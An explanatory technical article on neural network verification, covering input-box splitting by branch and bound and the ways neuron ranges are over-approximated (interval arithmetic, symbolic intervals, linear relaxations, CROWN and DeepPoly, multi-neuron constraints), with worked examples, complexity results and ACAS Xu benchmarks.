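# Splitting the input domain and over-approximating neuron ranges in neural network verification

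## What does it mean to verify a network on every input, and why is it hard?

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove mathematically that a trained network gives an acceptable output for every input in a stated region. It belongs to formal methods, the part of computer science that proves statements about programs instead of only testing them on sample inputs. The subject grew in the 2010s, as engineers began to consider using networks to control cars and aircraft and researchers found that tiny changes to an input can change a network's answer. Many verifiers combine two techniques. They over-approximate by computing, for each neuron, a range guaranteed to contain every value the neuron can take, and possibly others. If the output's range is too wide to show whether every output is acceptable, they split the input region into smaller pieces and repeat the calculation on each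 piece.

### Networks, boxes and properties

In a feed-forward network, numbers enter at an input layer and pass through a series of hidden layers to an output layer. Each hidden neuron takes a weighted sum of the values in the layer before it, adds a constant, and applies an activation function. The most common one in this field is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive number alone and replaces a negative one by 0. So hidden layer $i$ computes

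$$V_i = \max(0,\; W_i V_{i-1} + b_i),$$

where $W_i$ holds the weights, $b_i$ the constants, and the maximum applies to each neuron separately.

An input box gives a lower and an upper limit for each input. An output property is a condition on the outputs, such as one output never exceeding a given number. *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks* (Wu, Ozdemir et al., 2020) expresses the verification problem as an implication that if an input lies in the region, then the network's output satisfies the property. A counterexample is an input in the region whose output breaks the property, and the property holds exactly when no counterexample exists.

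Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*, give an example small enough to check by hand. The inputs are the distance $x$ to an intruding aircraft and the angle $y$ of its approach. Two hidden neurons compute $\max(0, 2x+3y)$ and $\max(0, x+y)$, and the output, a steering angle, is the first minus the second. The input box is $4 \le x \le 6$, $1 \le y \le 5$, and the property requires a steering angle of at most 20. Both weighted sums are positive everywhere in this box, so the ReLUs change nothing and the output is $x + 2y$, whose largest value is $6 + 10 = 16$. The property therefore holds at all of the infinitely many points in the box, but networks of a useful size do not simplify to one line of algebra like this.

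### Why tests do not add up to a proof

Suppose someone tries a network with a single input at a thousand points and every output is fine. Three extra ReLU neurons are enough to build the function

$$s(x) = \frac{c}{w}\big[\max(0,x-a) - 2\max(0,x-a-w) + \max(0,x-a-2w)\big],$$

which is zero everywhere except between $a$ and $a+2w$, where it rises to a spike of height $c$. Place the spike between two neighbouring test points, add it to the network's output, and all thousand tests come out as before although the property now fails. The same test record fits a correct network and a faulty one, and a million tests would only force the spike to be narrower. Tests could prove something if they came with a guaranteed limit on how fast the output can change from one test point to the next. But that limit has to come from an analysis of the weights, and then the analysis is doing the proving.

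More inputs make the gaps worse. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, mention that earlier certification work put an aircraft collision avoidance system through 1.5 million simulated encounters, and they consider this insufficient to rule out faults in a network with continuous inputs. For a sense of scale, 1.5 million points spread in a regular grid over five inputs leave about 17 values for each input. If one input is a distance running from 0 to 60,760 feet, neighbouring grid points lie some 3,800 feet apart. (A simulated encounter passes through many inputs on its way, so the real coverage was denser, but it still had gaps.)

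Sampling still does not count as proof. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on an annual contest in which one entrant, SobolBox, searches for violations by evenly spread sampling followed by local optimisation. Its developer describes its "no violation" answers as "high-confidence but unsound". Every instance in the contest's SoundnessBench problem set has a counterexample, so a tool that reports one of these properties as proved probably has a bug. Some of the counterexamples were deliberately placed where the usual gradient-based searches have trouble finding them.

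### Sound, complete, exhaustive

A verification method is sound if it never declares a false property proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a violation. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answered "unknown" would be sound. A single pass of range calculation over the whole box is more useful, but it is also sound without being complete. If the computed range satisfies the property, so does the network, but many true properties stay undecided because the computed range is too wide.

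Exhaustive verification proves that a property holds at every point of the stated input box. Katz and colleagues use the word much more loosely when they also call the 1.5 million simulations exhaustive testing. If a method splits the box, the pieces must together cover all of it. Wu and colleagues state the general rule that a divide-and-conquer verifier is sound and complete if the solver it applies to each piece is sound and complete and the pieces cover the whole input domain.

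### Two phases per neuron

The difficulty comes from the ReLU. Each ReLU neuron has two phases, active where its weighted sum is positive and inactive otherwise. Fixing the phase of every neuron reduces the network to a linear function. Checking that function against linear limits is a linear program, which computers solve quickly. But $n$ neurons allow up to $2^n$ patterns of phases, so a network with 300 neurons could require about $2 \times 10^{90}$ linear programs.

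Most of these patterns never occur. The toy network above has four conceivable patterns, but only one appears in its box. Still, there is almost certainly no method that can always avoid the enumeration. Katz and colleagues argued that deciding whether a violation exists is NP-complete, which places it among the hardest problems whose solutions are quick to check. No known algorithm solves such problems in time that grows only polynomially with their size, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

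Their argument turns a classic NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each joining three true-or-false variables (or their negations) by "or", and the task is to find values that make all the clauses true together. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU computes a clause:

$$y = 1 - \max(0,\; 1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3).$$

This gives 1 if at least one of the three terms is 1, and 0 if all are 0. The formula is satisfiable if the sum of the clause outputs can reach the number of clauses, so a verifier that determines whether it can also determines whether the formula is satisfiable.

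But a network's inputs range over all of $[0,1]$, so the construction must also exclude the values strictly between 0 and 1. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found that the part meant to exclude them lets them all through. They replaced it with $\max(0, \tfrac12 - x) + \max(0, x - \tfrac12) - \tfrac12$, which is zero only at $x=0$ and $x=1$. They also repaired the other half of the proof, that a solution is quick to check. The original proof used the offending input as evidence, without showing that it can always be written in a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange use the pattern of phases instead, because a linear program can complete the check once the pattern is given. The original claim therefore holds, and in a stronger form, because the problem is already hard with one hidden layer and one output. One of the 2025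 competition's problem sets uses the construction to encode 100 random 3-SAT formulas as networks, half with a solution and half without, so that the organisers know the right answers in advance.

These results concern finding a violation. A successful verifier solves the complementary problem of proving that there is none. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that this is correspondingly hard (coNP-hard) for networks with one hidden layer and a single output, on any full-dimensional region with flat sides, such as a box.

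Having few inputs makes verification much easier when the network has a single hidden layer. Each neuron changes phase along a flat surface in the input space, and $n$ such surfaces cut a space of $d$ dimensions into at most $\binom{n}{0} + \binom{n}{1} + \dots + \binom{n}{d}$ regions. For 50 neurons and five inputs, that is about 2.4 million regions, compared with $2^{50}$, or roughly $10^{15}$, if every pattern of phases could occur. The count still grows roughly like $n^d$, and according to *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025), essentially no algorithm can improve on how the running time of simple enumeration scales with the number of inputs. Having few inputs helps much less when the network can be deep. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, prove that verification stays NP-complete for networks with four inputs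 and at most four neurons per layer, provided the number of layers can grow.

These worst-case results imply that every complete verifier will probably take impossibly long on some networks. They don't establish whether those include the networks engineers care about.

### Reluplex, the exact solver

Reluplex, the solver that Katz and colleagues published, is complete and was the benchmark for the first tools that split the input box. It extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving systems of linear inequalities. Reluplex represents each ReLU by two variables, one for the weighted sum and one for the neuron's output, and allows them to violate the ReLU relation temporarily while it brings other variables within their limits. It then repairs the violations one at a time. It splits a neuron into separate active and inactive cases only after repairing it five times. On the aircraft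 networks described below, splitting about a tenth of the neurons was often enough to settle the phases of all the others. On eight simple queries with a limit of four hours, Reluplex solved all eight, the commercial optimiser Gurobi solved three, and two general-purpose logic solvers, Z3 and CVC4, solved none. The soundness proof assumes exact arithmetic, but the program uses floating-point numbers, so Katz and colleagues do not claim that the program itself is sound. Wang and colleagues compared ReluVal, their input-splitting tool, with Reluplex.

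### ACAS Xu, the standard test case

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers first stored its decisions in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concern about whether it would fit in the memory of certified avionics. They then explored replacing the table with neural networks that need less than 3 megabytes. The networks that researchers verify are an early prototype of that replacement. There are 45 of them, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. Each has five inputs, five outputs and six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons, for a total of 300 ReLUs. The outputs are scores for five advisories (clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right), and the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

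Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. Property 3 covers an intruder straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft, and requires that "clear of conflict" does not get the lowest score. At the speeds it specifies, the two aircraft are less than a second apart. Property 7 covers practically every input the network can receive, and requires that the network never advises a strong turn when the loss of vertical separation is still far off.

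| Input | Property 3 | Property 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the intruder | 1,500 to 1,800 ft | 0 to 60,760 ft |
| Direction of the intruder, from own heading | −0.06 to 0.06 rad | −π to π rad |
| Intruder's heading, relative to own | at least 3.10 rad | −π to π rad |
| Own speed | at least 980 ft/s | 100 to 1,200 ft/s |
| Intruder's speed | at least 960 ft/s | 0 to 1,200 ft/s |

If the top speed is taken to be 1,200 feet per second in both boxes, the box of property 3 is about one forty-millionth the size of the box of property 7. Reluplex proved property 3 for all 42 networks that the property covers, but it ran out of time on property 7, which concerns a single network. For property 8, it found a counterexample, an input on which the network disagreed with the lookup table.

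These networks are still used as a benchmark. The 2025 competition tested properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and the other six properties on one network each, for a total of 186 problems with a time limit of 116 seconds each. Part of their appeal is presumably that they have only five inputs, each with a physical meaning and natural limits, so "every input" is a box one can write down.

### The branch-and-bound loop

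Most of the tools discussed here use some version of branch and bound. This procedure keeps a list of boxes, which initially contains only the input box.

1. Take a box from the list and compute a range certain to contain the network's output on it.
2. If the whole range satisfies the property, discard the box and go to step 5.
3. Otherwise run the network on one or more points of the box, such as its midpoint. If an output breaks the property, stop and report the counterexample.
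4. If none does, cut the box in two and put both halves on the list.
5. Repeat while the list still holds a box. When none is left, the property is proved.

The toy network shows why step 4 is necessary. A coarse calculation puts its steering angle between 0 and 22, which does not rule out a value above 20, although the true maximum is 16. Splitting the inputs into smaller boxes gives narrower ranges, and *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) describes this as the standard way to turn an incomplete range calculation into a complete verifier. However, if only the inputs are split and the network's true worst case is exactly at the limit, the ranges may approach the limit forever without showing whether the network stays within it.

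A verifier can also split the problem into pieces other than boxes, for example by separating a neuron's active and inactive cases, as Reluplex does. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2019) shows that its branch-and-bound family includes earlier verification methods as special cases. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) lists the remaining choices as which piece to examine next, how to split it, and how to compute the bounds.

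For a property that holds, the running time depends on the number of sub-boxes and the work per sub-box. If the proof ends with $k$ sub-boxes that needed no further cutting, the verifier has examined $2k-1$ boxes, including the larger ones it cut along the way. At $t$ seconds per box, this takes $(2k-1)\,t$ seconds on one processor. A more precise range calculation raises $t$ and lowers $k$, so a method that takes ten times as long on each box reduces the total time only if it reduces the number of boxes by more than a factor of ten.

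## How are neuron ranges over-approximated, and what does each method cost?

The methods for computing neuron ranges differ in how much information they keep about how each neuron depends on the inputs. Keeping more information gives narrower ranges but takes more arithmetic. A convenient unit for measuring this arithmetic is one forward pass, which means running the network once on a single input.

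### Interval arithmetic

Interval arithmetic replaces each input and neuron value with a lower and an upper limit. To get the lower limit of a weighted sum, the verifier multiplies each positive weight by the lower limit of its input and each negative weight by the upper limit, then adds the results. It swaps the limits to get the upper one. A ReLU turns a range $[l,u]$ into $[\max(0,l), \max(0,u)]$, which is exact for that neuron alone. The method takes about as much computation as two forward passes, one for each limit.

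In the steering example, $x$ lies in $[4,6]$ and $y$ in $[1,5]$, so the hidden neuron $2x+3y$ lies in $[11,27]$ and $x+y$ lies in $[5,11]$. The ReLUs leave both ranges unchanged. The output is the first neuron minus the second, so interval arithmetic gives it a range from $11-11=0$ to $27-5=22$. The output can't reach 22, because that would require $x=6$ and $y=5$ in the first neuron but $x=4$ and $y=1$ in the second. This widening, called the dependency problem, occurs because interval arithmetic treats the two neurons as independent, although they share both inputs.

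The error comes entirely from the order of the arithmetic. The input $x$ can vary by 1 either side of its midpoint, and $y$ by 2. If the verifier subtracts the formulas before substituting the input bounds, the terms partly cancel and leave $x+2y$, which can vary by $1\cdot1 + 2\cdot2 = 5$ either way. Interval arithmetic bounds each formula before subtracting, so nothing cancels and the variation is $(2+1)\cdot 1 + (3+1)\cdot 2 = 11$ either way. The computed range is 22 wide, while the true range is 10 wide. In a deep network, this error recurs at every layer.

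Cutting the box reduces the error. If the verifier cuts $y$ at 3, the lower half gives $[11,21]$ and $[5,9]$ for the two neurons and $[2,16]$ for the output. The upper half gives $[17,27]$ and $[7,11]$ for the neurons and $[6,20]$ for the output. Together the halves cover $[2,20]$, which is still much wider than the true range but enough to prove that the steering angle never exceeds 20.

### Symbolic intervals

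Wang and colleagues built ReluVal to preserve these cancellations. It gives each neuron a symbolic interval, a pair of linear formulas in the inputs that bound the neuron's value from below and above. In the first layer, both formulas are the neuron's weighted sum. In later layers, a neuron's upper formula combines the previous layer's upper formulas where the weights are positive and its lower formulas where they are negative. The lower formula does the opposite. To get a numeric bound, the verifier sets each input to the end of its range that minimizes the lower formula or maximizes the upper one.

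With this method the steering example needs no cut. The output carries the formula $x+2y$, whose range on the box, $[6,16]$, is exact.

What happens at a ReLU depends on the neuron's computed range $[l,u]$:

- If $l \ge 0$, the neuron is always active and its formulas pass through unchanged.
- If $u \le 0$, it is always inactive and both formulas become 0.
- If $l < 0 < u$, the neuron is unstable and no single linear formula describes its output. ReluVal then gives up the formulas and uses the plain numbers 0 and $u$, a step called concretisation.

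Apart from rounding, concretisation is the only source of error in this method. Wang and colleagues prove that the resulting range always contains the true one and is never wider than the range from interval arithmetic.

The amount of computation depends on the number of inputs. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs, so each formula has five coefficients and a constant. Each neuron has two formulas, so ReluVal stores 12 numbers per neuron instead of the one in a forward pass, and it takes about as much computation as 12 forward passes. For an image with 784 pixels, it would store 1,570 numbers per neuron.

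In 2018, Wang and colleagues reported that symbolic intervals reduced the estimation error by 85.67% compared with plain interval arithmetic. They don't break this figure down by network or by size of input box, and it must depend heavily on both, because the reduction is 100% when every neuron is stable and can be zero when even one is not. In full verification runs, where both versions could keep splitting the input box, symbolic intervals reduced the total running time by 99.99%, so the narrower ranges saved far more time than the extra arithmetic took.

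A single unstable neuron is enough to remove the advantage. Take

$$g(x) = \max(0,x) - \tfrac{x}{2} \quad\text{on } [-1,1].$$

The function $\max(0,x) - x/2$ on $[-1,1]$ equals $x/2$ for positive $x$ and $-x/2$ for negative $x$, so its true range is $[0,\,0.5]$. A network can carry $x$ past the ReLU with a second neuron, $\max(0,x+1)$, which is always active on this box. Interval arithmetic bounds $\max(0,x)$ by $[0,1]$ and $x/2$ by $[-0.5,\,0.5]$, which gives an output range of $[-0.5,\,1.5]$. ReluVal replaces the lower and upper bounds of the unstable neuron $\max(0,x)$ with the constants 0 and 1, so the output lies between $0 - x/2$ and $1 - x/2$. This again gives $[-0.5,\,1.5]$, which is four times as wide as the true range.

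Splitting the input domain at 0 makes ReluVal's output bounds exact. The neuron is inactive on $[-1,0]$, where the formula is $-x/2$, and active on $[0,1]$, where it is $x/2$, so both halves give $[0,\,0.5]$. Interval arithmetic is still loose after the split. On the right half, it subtracts $[0,\,0.5]$ from $[0,1]$ as if the two were unrelated and gets $[-0.5,\,1]$.

### Linear relaxation

Instead of discarding the formulas at an unstable neuron, a verifier can enclose the ReLU between two straight lines. If $z$ is the neuron's weighted sum and its range is $[l,u]$ with $l<0<u$, then

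$$\alpha z \;\le\; \max(0,z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, $(l,0)$ and $(u,u)$, and is the tightest straight line above it. The lower line passes through the origin and can have any slope from 0 to 1. Both lines are linear in $z$, so they preserve the output's dependence on the inputs. This rule has remained standard since 2018, and *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) gives it in the same form.

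The error of the upper line is easy to work out. To the left of 0, the ReLU is flat and the line rises, so the gap between them grows. To the right of 0, the gap is

$$\frac{u(z-l)}{u-l} - z = \frac{-l\,(u-z)}{u-l},$$

which shrinks to nothing at $z=u$. The gap is therefore greatest at $z=0$, where it equals $-lu/(u-l)$. If $w=u-l$ is the width of the range and a fraction $p$ of it lies above zero, then $u=pw$, $-l=(1-p)w$, and the greatest gap is $p(1-p)\,w$. This is at most $w/4$, and it reaches that value only when zero is in the middle of the range.

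Concretisation has an upper error of up to $u$, which is always larger than the line's greatest error. How much larger depends on whether most of the range is above or below zero. For a neuron with range $[-1,9]$, the greatest error is 0.9 with the line and 9 with concretisation. For $[-9,1]$, the errors are 0.9 and 1, so the line hardly helps if a neuron is mostly inactive.

ReluVal's successor, Neurify, uses this relaxation with a lower slope of $u/(u-l)$, which makes the two lines parallel (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018, *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks*). A lower line of slope $\alpha$ falls below the ReLU by $-\alpha l$ at the left end of the range and by $(1-\alpha)u$ at the right end. These gaps are equal when $\alpha = u/(u-l)$, and any other slope makes one of them bigger. Neurify's slope therefore minimizes the worst-case gap below the ReLU, and this gap is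 also $-lu/(u-l)$.

In deeper layers, a neuron's lower and upper formulas differ, and Neurify relaxes each using its own limits. Suppose the lower formula ranges over $[-4,2]$ and the upper formula over $[-2,4]$. A single relaxation for the combined range $[-4,4]$ would have a largest gap of 2. Relaxing the formulas separately reduces it to $8/6$, or about 1.33.

Neurify still carries two formulas per neuron, so a pass takes about as much computation as in ReluVal. Wang and colleagues found that the relaxation cut, on average, 59.64% more of the overestimation error than ReluVal's symbolic intervals. They also measured output ranges on three classifiers of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, using 100 images and five sizes of perturbation. The average widths were between 44% and 49% of those from plain interval arithmetic. This improvement is smaller than ReluVal's 85.67%, but the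 two figures aren't directly comparable because a width includes the true range, which no method can reduce. Larger perturbations are also likely to make many neurons unstable. In the fairest test of the relaxation itself, they added it to ReluVal and left the splitting method unchanged. With ten minutes per image, the modified tool settled 15% more cases on average.

On $g$, Neurify's lower slope is $1/(1+1)=0.5$. The lower formula is $x/2-x/2=0$ and the upper one is $(x+1)/2-x/2=0.5$, so the range $[0, 0.5]$ is exact, though partly by luck. For $\max(0,x)$ on its own, the same slope gives a lower limit of $-0.5$, while interval arithmetic gives the correct limit of 0. So a linear relaxation is not always tighter than plain intervals. Since both are sound, a verifier can compute both and keep the tighter limit.

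### Substituting backwards from the output

Neurify builds its formulas from the inputs forwards, so it can miss cancellations that appear only in later layers. Suppose $h=\max(0,x)$ on $[-1,1]$, the next layer computes $h+2$ and $h+1$, and the output is their difference, which is always 1. Neurify bounds $h$ between $x/2$ and $(x+1)/2$. To get the output's upper limit, it subtracts the lower formula for $h+1$ from the upper formula for $h+2$, which gives $(x+1)/2 + 2 - (x/2+1) = 1.5$. The lower limit is 0.5 by the same method, so Neurify gives the constant output a range of $[0.5,\,1.5]$.

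CROWN and DeepPoly, two closely related methods, avoid this by starting at the output. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, describe the procedure as the α,β-CROWN verifier now uses it. To find a lower limit for the output, it works as follows:

1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the neurons in the last hidden layer.
2. Replace each unstable neuron by its lower line if its coefficient is positive and by its upper line if its coefficient is negative. Stable neurons need no approximation.
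3. Replace each neuron's input by its weighted sum of the layer before, and collect the terms.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only the network's inputs remain, then set each input to the end of its range that makes the result smallest.

Computing an upper limit follows the same steps, with the lines in step 2 swapped. In the example above, collecting the terms cancels $h$ before any line replaces it, so the result is exactly 1. For $g$ with a lower slope of 0, the lower formula is $-x/2$ and the upper formula is the constant 0.5, which gives $[-0.5,\,0.5]$. This range is half as wide as the interval result but twice as wide as the true range.

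According to Li and colleagues, one such pass takes about as long as a standard gradient computation in training. But the verifier must first find $l$ and $u$ for every unstable neuron, because the lines depend on them. The simplest and tightest way is to run the same procedure from each hidden neuron back to the inputs, but the running time then grows with the square of the number of layers (Kern, Antal and colleagues, 2026, *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*).

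Most of the computation goes into finding these neuron ranges. The table below gives the number of multiplications in a straightforward implementation, as a multiple of one forward pass. The counts include finding limits for all the hidden neurons and for one output quantity. The digit classifier is the larger of the fully connected MNIST networks on which Wang and colleagues tested their tools.

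| Network | Interval arithmetic | Formulas built forwards (ReluVal, Neurify) | Backward substitution (CROWN, DeepPoly) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu: 5 inputs, six layers of 50 neurons | 2 | about 12 | about 200 |
| Digit classifier: 784 inputs, two layers of 512 neurons | 2 | about 630 | about 620 |

Building the formulas forwards takes little computation with five inputs because each formula is short. With 784 inputs, the formulas are so long that backward substitution takes no more computation than building them forwards. The count doesn't measure how well the arithmetic suits the hardware. Large matrix products run efficiently on graphics processors, so the actual running times can be much closer together than the counts of 12 and 200.

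The original CROWN paper, *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018), let the lines be chosen separately for each neuron. This gave tighter guarantees than Fast-Lin, an earlier method that is a special case of CROWN.

### Choosing the slopes

The best lower slope for a neuron depends on what the rest of the network does with its output. Consider $\max(0,x) - cx$ on $[-1,1]$, where $c$ is between 0 and 1. Its true minimum is 0. Replacing the ReLU with the lower bound $\alpha x$ gives $(\alpha-c)x$, whose minimum is $-|\alpha-c|$, so the result is exact only if $\alpha=c$. The ReLU and its input range are the same for every $c$, so no rule based only on the neuron can always find the best slope.

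Kern and colleagues report that most methods choose the lines that enclose the smallest area over the neuron's range. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) likewise measures a neuron's relaxation error as the area between the lines and the ReLU. The area between the upper and the lower line is

$$\frac{u(u-l)}{2} - \alpha\,\frac{u^2-l^2}{2}.$$

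The area is smallest at $\alpha=1$ if the neuron's range extends further above zero than below, and at $\alpha=0$ if it extends further below. On $[-1,1]$, the area is 1 for every slope. The slopes 0, 0.5 and 1 therefore tie under the smallest-area rule for $g$, although 0.5 gives the exact range and the other two give a lower limit of $-0.5$.

α-CROWN, the version of CROWN with optimised slopes, searches for the slopes that give the best final limit. Every slope from 0 to 1 is sound, so the search can't produce a false proof, and the verifier can stop whenever it likes and keep the best limit found so far. The search uses gradients, as training does, but adjusts the slopes instead of the weights. For $g$, the lower limit is $\alpha-0.5$ while $\alpha$ is below 0.5, so the gradient pushes the slope up from 0 until it reaches 0.5 and the range is exact.

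Each step of the search requires another backward substitution. If the verifier keeps the neuron ranges fixed and adjusts only the slopes used for the final output, a step takes as much computation as a few forward passes. If it also optimises the slopes behind every neuron range, each step takes at least as much computation as the whole calculation without the search. On an ACAS Xu network, 20 such steps would take roughly 4,000 forward passes, plus the gradient computation. The search is worthwhile if it saves enough cutting. On $g$, one cut at 0 gives the same exact range without any search.

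For activation functions other than the ReLU, drawing suitable lines is harder. Kern and colleagues handle them by fixing a slope $m$ and then shifting the line up until it lies above the function everywhere on the range. For a function $f$, the required shift is

$$b(m) = \max_{l\le x\le u}\,\big(f(x) - mx\big).$$

The greatest value occurs at one of the ends or at a point where the function has slope $m$. Take $\tanh$, a smooth S-shaped activation function, on $[-1,1]$ with a slope of 0.5. Its own slope is 0.5 at $x\approx\pm0.881$, and the shift is about 0.266, so $\tanh(x)$ lies between $0.5x-0.266$ and $0.5x+0.266$. A different slope gives another sound pair of lines, so a gradient search can choose the slope here too. If there is no formula for the points of equal slope, the method encloses the function between chains of straight segments once, before the search starts. In experiments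 on several activation functions, many of which had no purpose-built relaxation, the method verified 7.8 times as many properties as existing methods in the best case.

### Linear programs

A single lower line can't express both lower constraints on a ReLU, whose output is at least 0 and at least $z$. Together with the upper line, these constraints enclose the ReLU's graph in a triangle, a relaxation Ehlers proposed in 2017. A linear-programming solver can apply all three constraints to every unstable neuron and find the smallest output they allow. For $g$, it finds the exact minimum, which is 0 because $\max(0,x)-x/2$ is never negative.

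A single lower line is a mixture of the constraints "at least 0" and "at least $z$", since adding $(1-\alpha)$ times the first to $\alpha$ times the second gives "at least $\alpha z$". Optimising the line's slope means looking for the best mixture, which a linear-program solver finds automatically. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes α-CROWN's limits as competitive with those from linear programs, and its calculation as efficient on graphics processors. Kern and colleagues add that if each neuron has only one upper and one lower line, backward substitution gives the same answer as a linear program under mild conditions, and is much faster. This is why current verifiers seldom use a general solver to bound neurons. That would take two linear programs per neuron, or 600 for an ACAS Xu network, each with hundreds of variables.

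The accuracy of the triangles also depends on the ranges the verifier uses to draw them. Wang and colleagues note that Ehlers found $l$ and $u$ with plain interval arithmetic, which led to large errors even though the relaxation itself was tighter than ReluVal's.

### Constraints on several neurons at once

Even the best triangle for every neuron leaves some error, because each triangle ignores the other neurons. In *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish the looseness of the lines from the looseness of the region over which those lines must hold. They show that within a single layer, the best slopes in α-CROWN remove all the looseness of the lines. The remaining looseness arises because the verifier combines the neuron ranges into a box, which includes many combinations of values that no input can produce.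 In the steering example, the neuron ranges $[11,27]$ and $[5,11]$ form a box of area 96, but the pairs of values that occur fill a parallelogram of area 8. The extra area causes no error in that example because both neurons are stable and need no relaxation.

With unstable neurons it can matter. Let $x$ and $y$ both lie in $[-1,1]$, and let

$$h_1=\max(0,\,x+y), \qquad h_2=\max(0,\,x-y).$$

Each weighted sum ranges over $[-2,2]$, so the upper lines are $h_1 \le (x+y+2)/2$ and $h_2 \le (x-y+2)/2$. Adding them gives $h_1+h_2 \le x+2$, which is at most 3. A linear program with both triangles also returns 3, but the true maximum is 2. Changing the lower slopes can't tighten the bound because the error comes from the upper lines.

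A constraint that involves both neurons closes the gap:

$$h_1+h_2 \le x+1.$$

This constraint holds because the sum is $2x$ when both neurons are active, $x+|y|$ when one is, and 0 when neither is, and none of these exceeds $x+1$ on the box. With the constraint added, the computed maximum is exactly 2. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, call the limit on methods that treat neurons separately the convex relaxation barrier. Multi-neuron constraints can overcome this limit.

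Shmuel and Katz use constraints in which each neuron in a group has a coefficient of $-1$, 0 or 1, and at least two coefficients are not zero. A group of $d$ neurons then has $3^d-2d-1$ combinations of coefficients, which is 4 for two neurons, 20 for three and 72 for four. Because the verifier has to solve an optimisation problem to find how tight each constraint can be, they limit groups to two or three neurons.

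Other recent methods obtain extra constraints with less computation. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) treats CROWN and DeepPoly as the fast base calculation and describes several additions to it. GCP-CROWN and BICCOS add cutting planes, which are linear constraints that exclude impossible combinations of values, to the backward substitution. Clip-and-Verify reuses linear constraints that the verifier has already produced. If the limit in the steering example were 12 instead of 20, a violation would require $x+2y>12$. Since $x$ is at most 6, $y$ would have to exceed 3, so the verifier could discard everything below $y=3$ without examining it. The update is a short formula for each input and needs no linear program.

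Semidefinite programs, a more general kind of optimisation problem, can give even tighter bounds when the input region is a ball instead of a box. According to Chiu and colleagues, they remain impractical for networks with more than about 10,000 neurons, while bound propagation can handle networks with millions. Their own method, designed for balls, brings some of that tightness to backward substitution. They consider existing bound propagation already effective on boxes.

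Shmuel and Katz tested whether tighter ranges are worth the extra computation. They added their method to the Marabou verifier and ran 344 queries about whether a digit classifier's outputs stay nearly constant when an image changes slightly. Each query had a limit of 14,100 seconds, just under four hours. They compared three versions of Marabou. The first used only DeepPoly. The other two started with multi-neuron constraints, one for a few selected neurons and the other for nearly all the unstable neurons, and then used DeepPoly.

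| Initial range calculation | Queries solved, out of 344 | Average time per solved query |
|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly alone | 202 | 751 s |
| Multi-neuron constraints for selected neurons | 301 | 619 s |
| Multi-neuron constraints for nearly all neurons | 94 | 4,622 s |

Each version solved a different set of queries and its average covers only those, so the number solved is the better comparison. A few well-chosen constraints helped considerably, but constraints for nearly every neuron used up so much of the time limit that Marabou solved fewer than half as many queries as with DeepPoly alone. Plain DeepPoly was the fastest on many easy queries. On one of the six networks, however, the most computationally intensive version solved all 36 queries, compared with 29 for the selective version and 10 for DeepPoly, though it took an average of 6,485 seconds per query.

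## How much precision does bisection buy, and how many sub-boxes does it take?

A verifier can tighten its ranges by applying the same calculation to smaller boxes. Interval analysis guarantees that the error shrinks at least in proportion to the side lengths of the sub-boxes. However, the number of sub-boxes needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so the same gain in precision can take a few dozen sub-boxes for a network with two inputs and too many to process for an image classifier.

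### The convergence theorem

The guarantee relies on two properties of plain interval arithmetic. First, if one box contains another, the range computed for the smaller box lies inside the range computed for the larger one. Second, the output range is at most $L$ times as wide as the box, where $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of the interval calculation and a box's width is the length of its longest side. Wang and colleagues show that interval arithmetic on a ReLU network has both properties, because weighted sums and ReLUs have them and chaining these steps preserves them.

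Suppose the verifier cuts each side of a box of width $w$ into $N$ equal parts, computes a range on every sub-box and combines the ranges into one. The excess width, meaning the width of the combined range minus the width of the true one, is then at most

$$\frac{2Lw}{N}.$$

Wang and colleagues take this result from the textbook *Introduction to Interval Analysis* by Moore, Kearfott and Cloud (2009). It holds because the sub-box with the highest upper bound has a range at most $Lw/N$ wide, and that range contains at least one value that the network really produces. The upper bound is therefore at most $Lw/N$ above the true maximum. The same argument applies to the lower bound, which gives the factor of 2.

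Brucker and Stell (2025), in *(Extended) Interval Analysis*, give a proof of convergence verified in Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs. They mention the security analysis of neural networks as a promising application. The bound also holds for ReluVal's symbolic intervals, because the symbolic range on each sub-box lies inside the plain interval range.

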